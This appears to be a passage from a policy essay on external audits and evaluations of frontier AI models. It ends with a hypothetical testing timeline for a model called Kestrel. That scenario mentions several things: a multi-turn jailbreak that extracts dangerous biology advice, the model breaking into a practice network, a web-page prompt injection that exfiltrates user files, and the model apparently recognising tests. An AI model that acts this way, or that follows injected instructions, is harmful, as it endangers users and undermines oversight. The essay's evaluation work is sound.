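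Giving an outside reviewer access has already led to one useful public disagreement. Anthropic let METR read a private version of its August risk report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. People who read only Anthropic's report would have had much less reason to question its position on the threshold.

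### From promises to laws

Anthropic could end METR's access, and the White House accord of 29 September is not much more binding. The Associated Press reported that its signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

State legislators have tried several ways to make external checks more dependable. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. That would encourage developers to take part, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, and an injured person could lose a good claim because of a certifier's mistake. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required auditors to register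 with the state and let the public report misconduct by them.

Annual audits work well for checking whether a company follows its own rules, but a developer may release several models between audits. A law would therefore also need to require tests of each major model. AB 1405's register would be a sensible addition to either requirement because it would at least let the public see who the auditors are.

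### How far to go

The Frontier Model Forum sees outside assessment as a complement to a company's own testing. Evaluators can confirm that the company's tests were sound, try other methods, and supply skills the company lacks. Few people would dispute this, since developers know their systems best and will always do most of the testing. People disagree about whether a developer should be allowed to decline an outside assessment or ignore its result.

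Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities*, an advocacy newsletter, argues that even a trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it, and that no meaningful rule would yet stop a model because of a bad result. This seems right, and the Belfer Center's findings that companies seldom respond publicly to evaluators are some evidence for it. But such a rule would require a test reliable enough to justify stopping a model.

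In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that such tests exist for the risk of losing control of AI. She values outside checks but worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could prove or disprove, and because it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests has merely learned to pass them. She fears that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone relies on judgements they can't inspect.

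Her argument supports requiring developers to allow external testing before requiring their models to pass it. A law could oblige large developers to admit evaluators, let them publish, and answer each serious finding in writing. It could allow a release to be delayed only for the few risks that evaluators can measure fairly well, such as whether an agent can break into a defended network. That would leave some dangerous models on the market, but requiring models to pass a poor test could do the same and also falsely reassure people.

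Opponents of mandatory review also object to the delay. Twenty business days is a long time in this industry, and the model may change so much during testing that the results no longer apply. Evaluators can reduce the delay by testing earlier versions while the developer runs its own tests, then repeating only the most important tests on the final version. Some delay would remain, and a hospital that needs better security software, for example, would have to wait longer for it.

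The risk of leaks is a better argument against sharing weights and full datasets than against outside testing in general, since evaluators can do most of the testing on the developer's servers. Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. Three limited audits at the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate would cost $1.8 million, less than 0.4% of a company's revenue if it takes in $500 million a year.

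The same testing costs could ruin a start-up, and large companies could hire most of the qualified evaluators, leaving smaller rivals to wait. Exempting small developers would deal with the cost, but the exemption shouldn't cover a small company with an unusually dangerous model. The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix, and is a good reason to introduce the duties gradually, beginning with the most capable models.

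### One model from training to six months after release

Suppose a large developer is training a model called Kestrel. The table shows one way to test it that combines these proposals. No country requires the whole process today.

| Stage | Who tests | What they see | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer and an embedded evaluator | Training plans, early versions, controlled searches of the data | Nothing yet |
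| Before wide internal use | The same, with a cybersecurity evaluator | A version without refusals; the company's monitoring and security | A short notice of the risks tested and the limits on staff use |
| 20 business days before release | Specialists in biology, cybersecurity and deception | AL2 access; activations for the deception specialist | Nothing yet |
| Release | – | – | A system card, the evaluators' own statements, data figures |
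| Months 1 to 5 | Anyone; approved researchers | The released model; consenting users' conversations | Flaws, once the developer has had time to fix them |
| Month 6 | The original evaluators | The current model and safeguards | Each serious finding, the company's response, the new result |

During training, the embedded evaluator searches Kestrel's data for questions from the public tests whose scores the developer plans to report. It finds exact copies of 8% of the questions in one coding test and paraphrases of another 15%. It also finds 3,000 practice conversations that closely resemble a test of whether agents resist being shut down. The developer may keep all of this material, but it must report the coding score on the remaining 77%. The deception specialist knows to write new situations instead of relying on the shutdown test.

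Before the developer's engineers start using Kestrel widely, the cybersecurity evaluator gives an early version 50 attempts to break into a practice network with no internet connection. Kestrel succeeds twice. Each attempt costs $400, so a success costs about $10,000, which many criminals could afford. The developer restricts Kestrel to a small group of staff until its monitoring reliably detects such attempts, and publishes a notice about the restriction that doesn't describe the attack.

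Four weeks before the planned release, the specialists begin work on a nearly finished version. On day 12, the biology evaluator finds that Kestrel will give dangerous advice if the user spreads a request over several messages. The developer improves its filters by day 17. The remaining three days are too few for a proper retest, so the developer delays the release by a week, and the evaluator repeats the test with conversations it had kept in reserve. The method now works in 3% of conversations, down from 40%.

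The developer wants to remove the method and the success rates from the biology evaluator's statement. The evaluator agrees to remove the method, which would help an attacker, but not the rates. Under the agreement, the developer can withhold the rates for now, and the evaluator can tell readers that the developer has removed figures the evaluator thinks they should see. A second evaluator reads the full version and agrees that the rates pose no danger. The developer restores them before release.

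The system card therefore gives the biology result before and after the fix, the coding score with and without the leaked questions, and a sentence about the 3,000 practice conversations. It also states how much dangerous material the developer filtered out of the training data and which models wrote the synthetic data. The deception specialist reports that Kestrel behaved well but showed internal signs of recognising a test in one situation out of ten, so readers know to treat the good behaviour with caution.

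In the third month, a student discovers that hidden instructions on a web page can make Kestrel send a user's files to a stranger. She reports this through a shared centre, which finds the same flaw in two other companies' models. All three companies have 30 business days to fix it before she publishes. Meanwhile, researchers are following several thousand consenting users to see whether any become dependent on Kestrel, which no test before release could have shown.

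At six months, the original evaluators test the version customers now use. The hidden instructions no longer work, but the biology evaluator's old method succeeds in 11% of conversations because an update in the fourth month weakened the filters. The developer has to publish that figure along with a plan to repair the filters, and the evaluator will test the repair.
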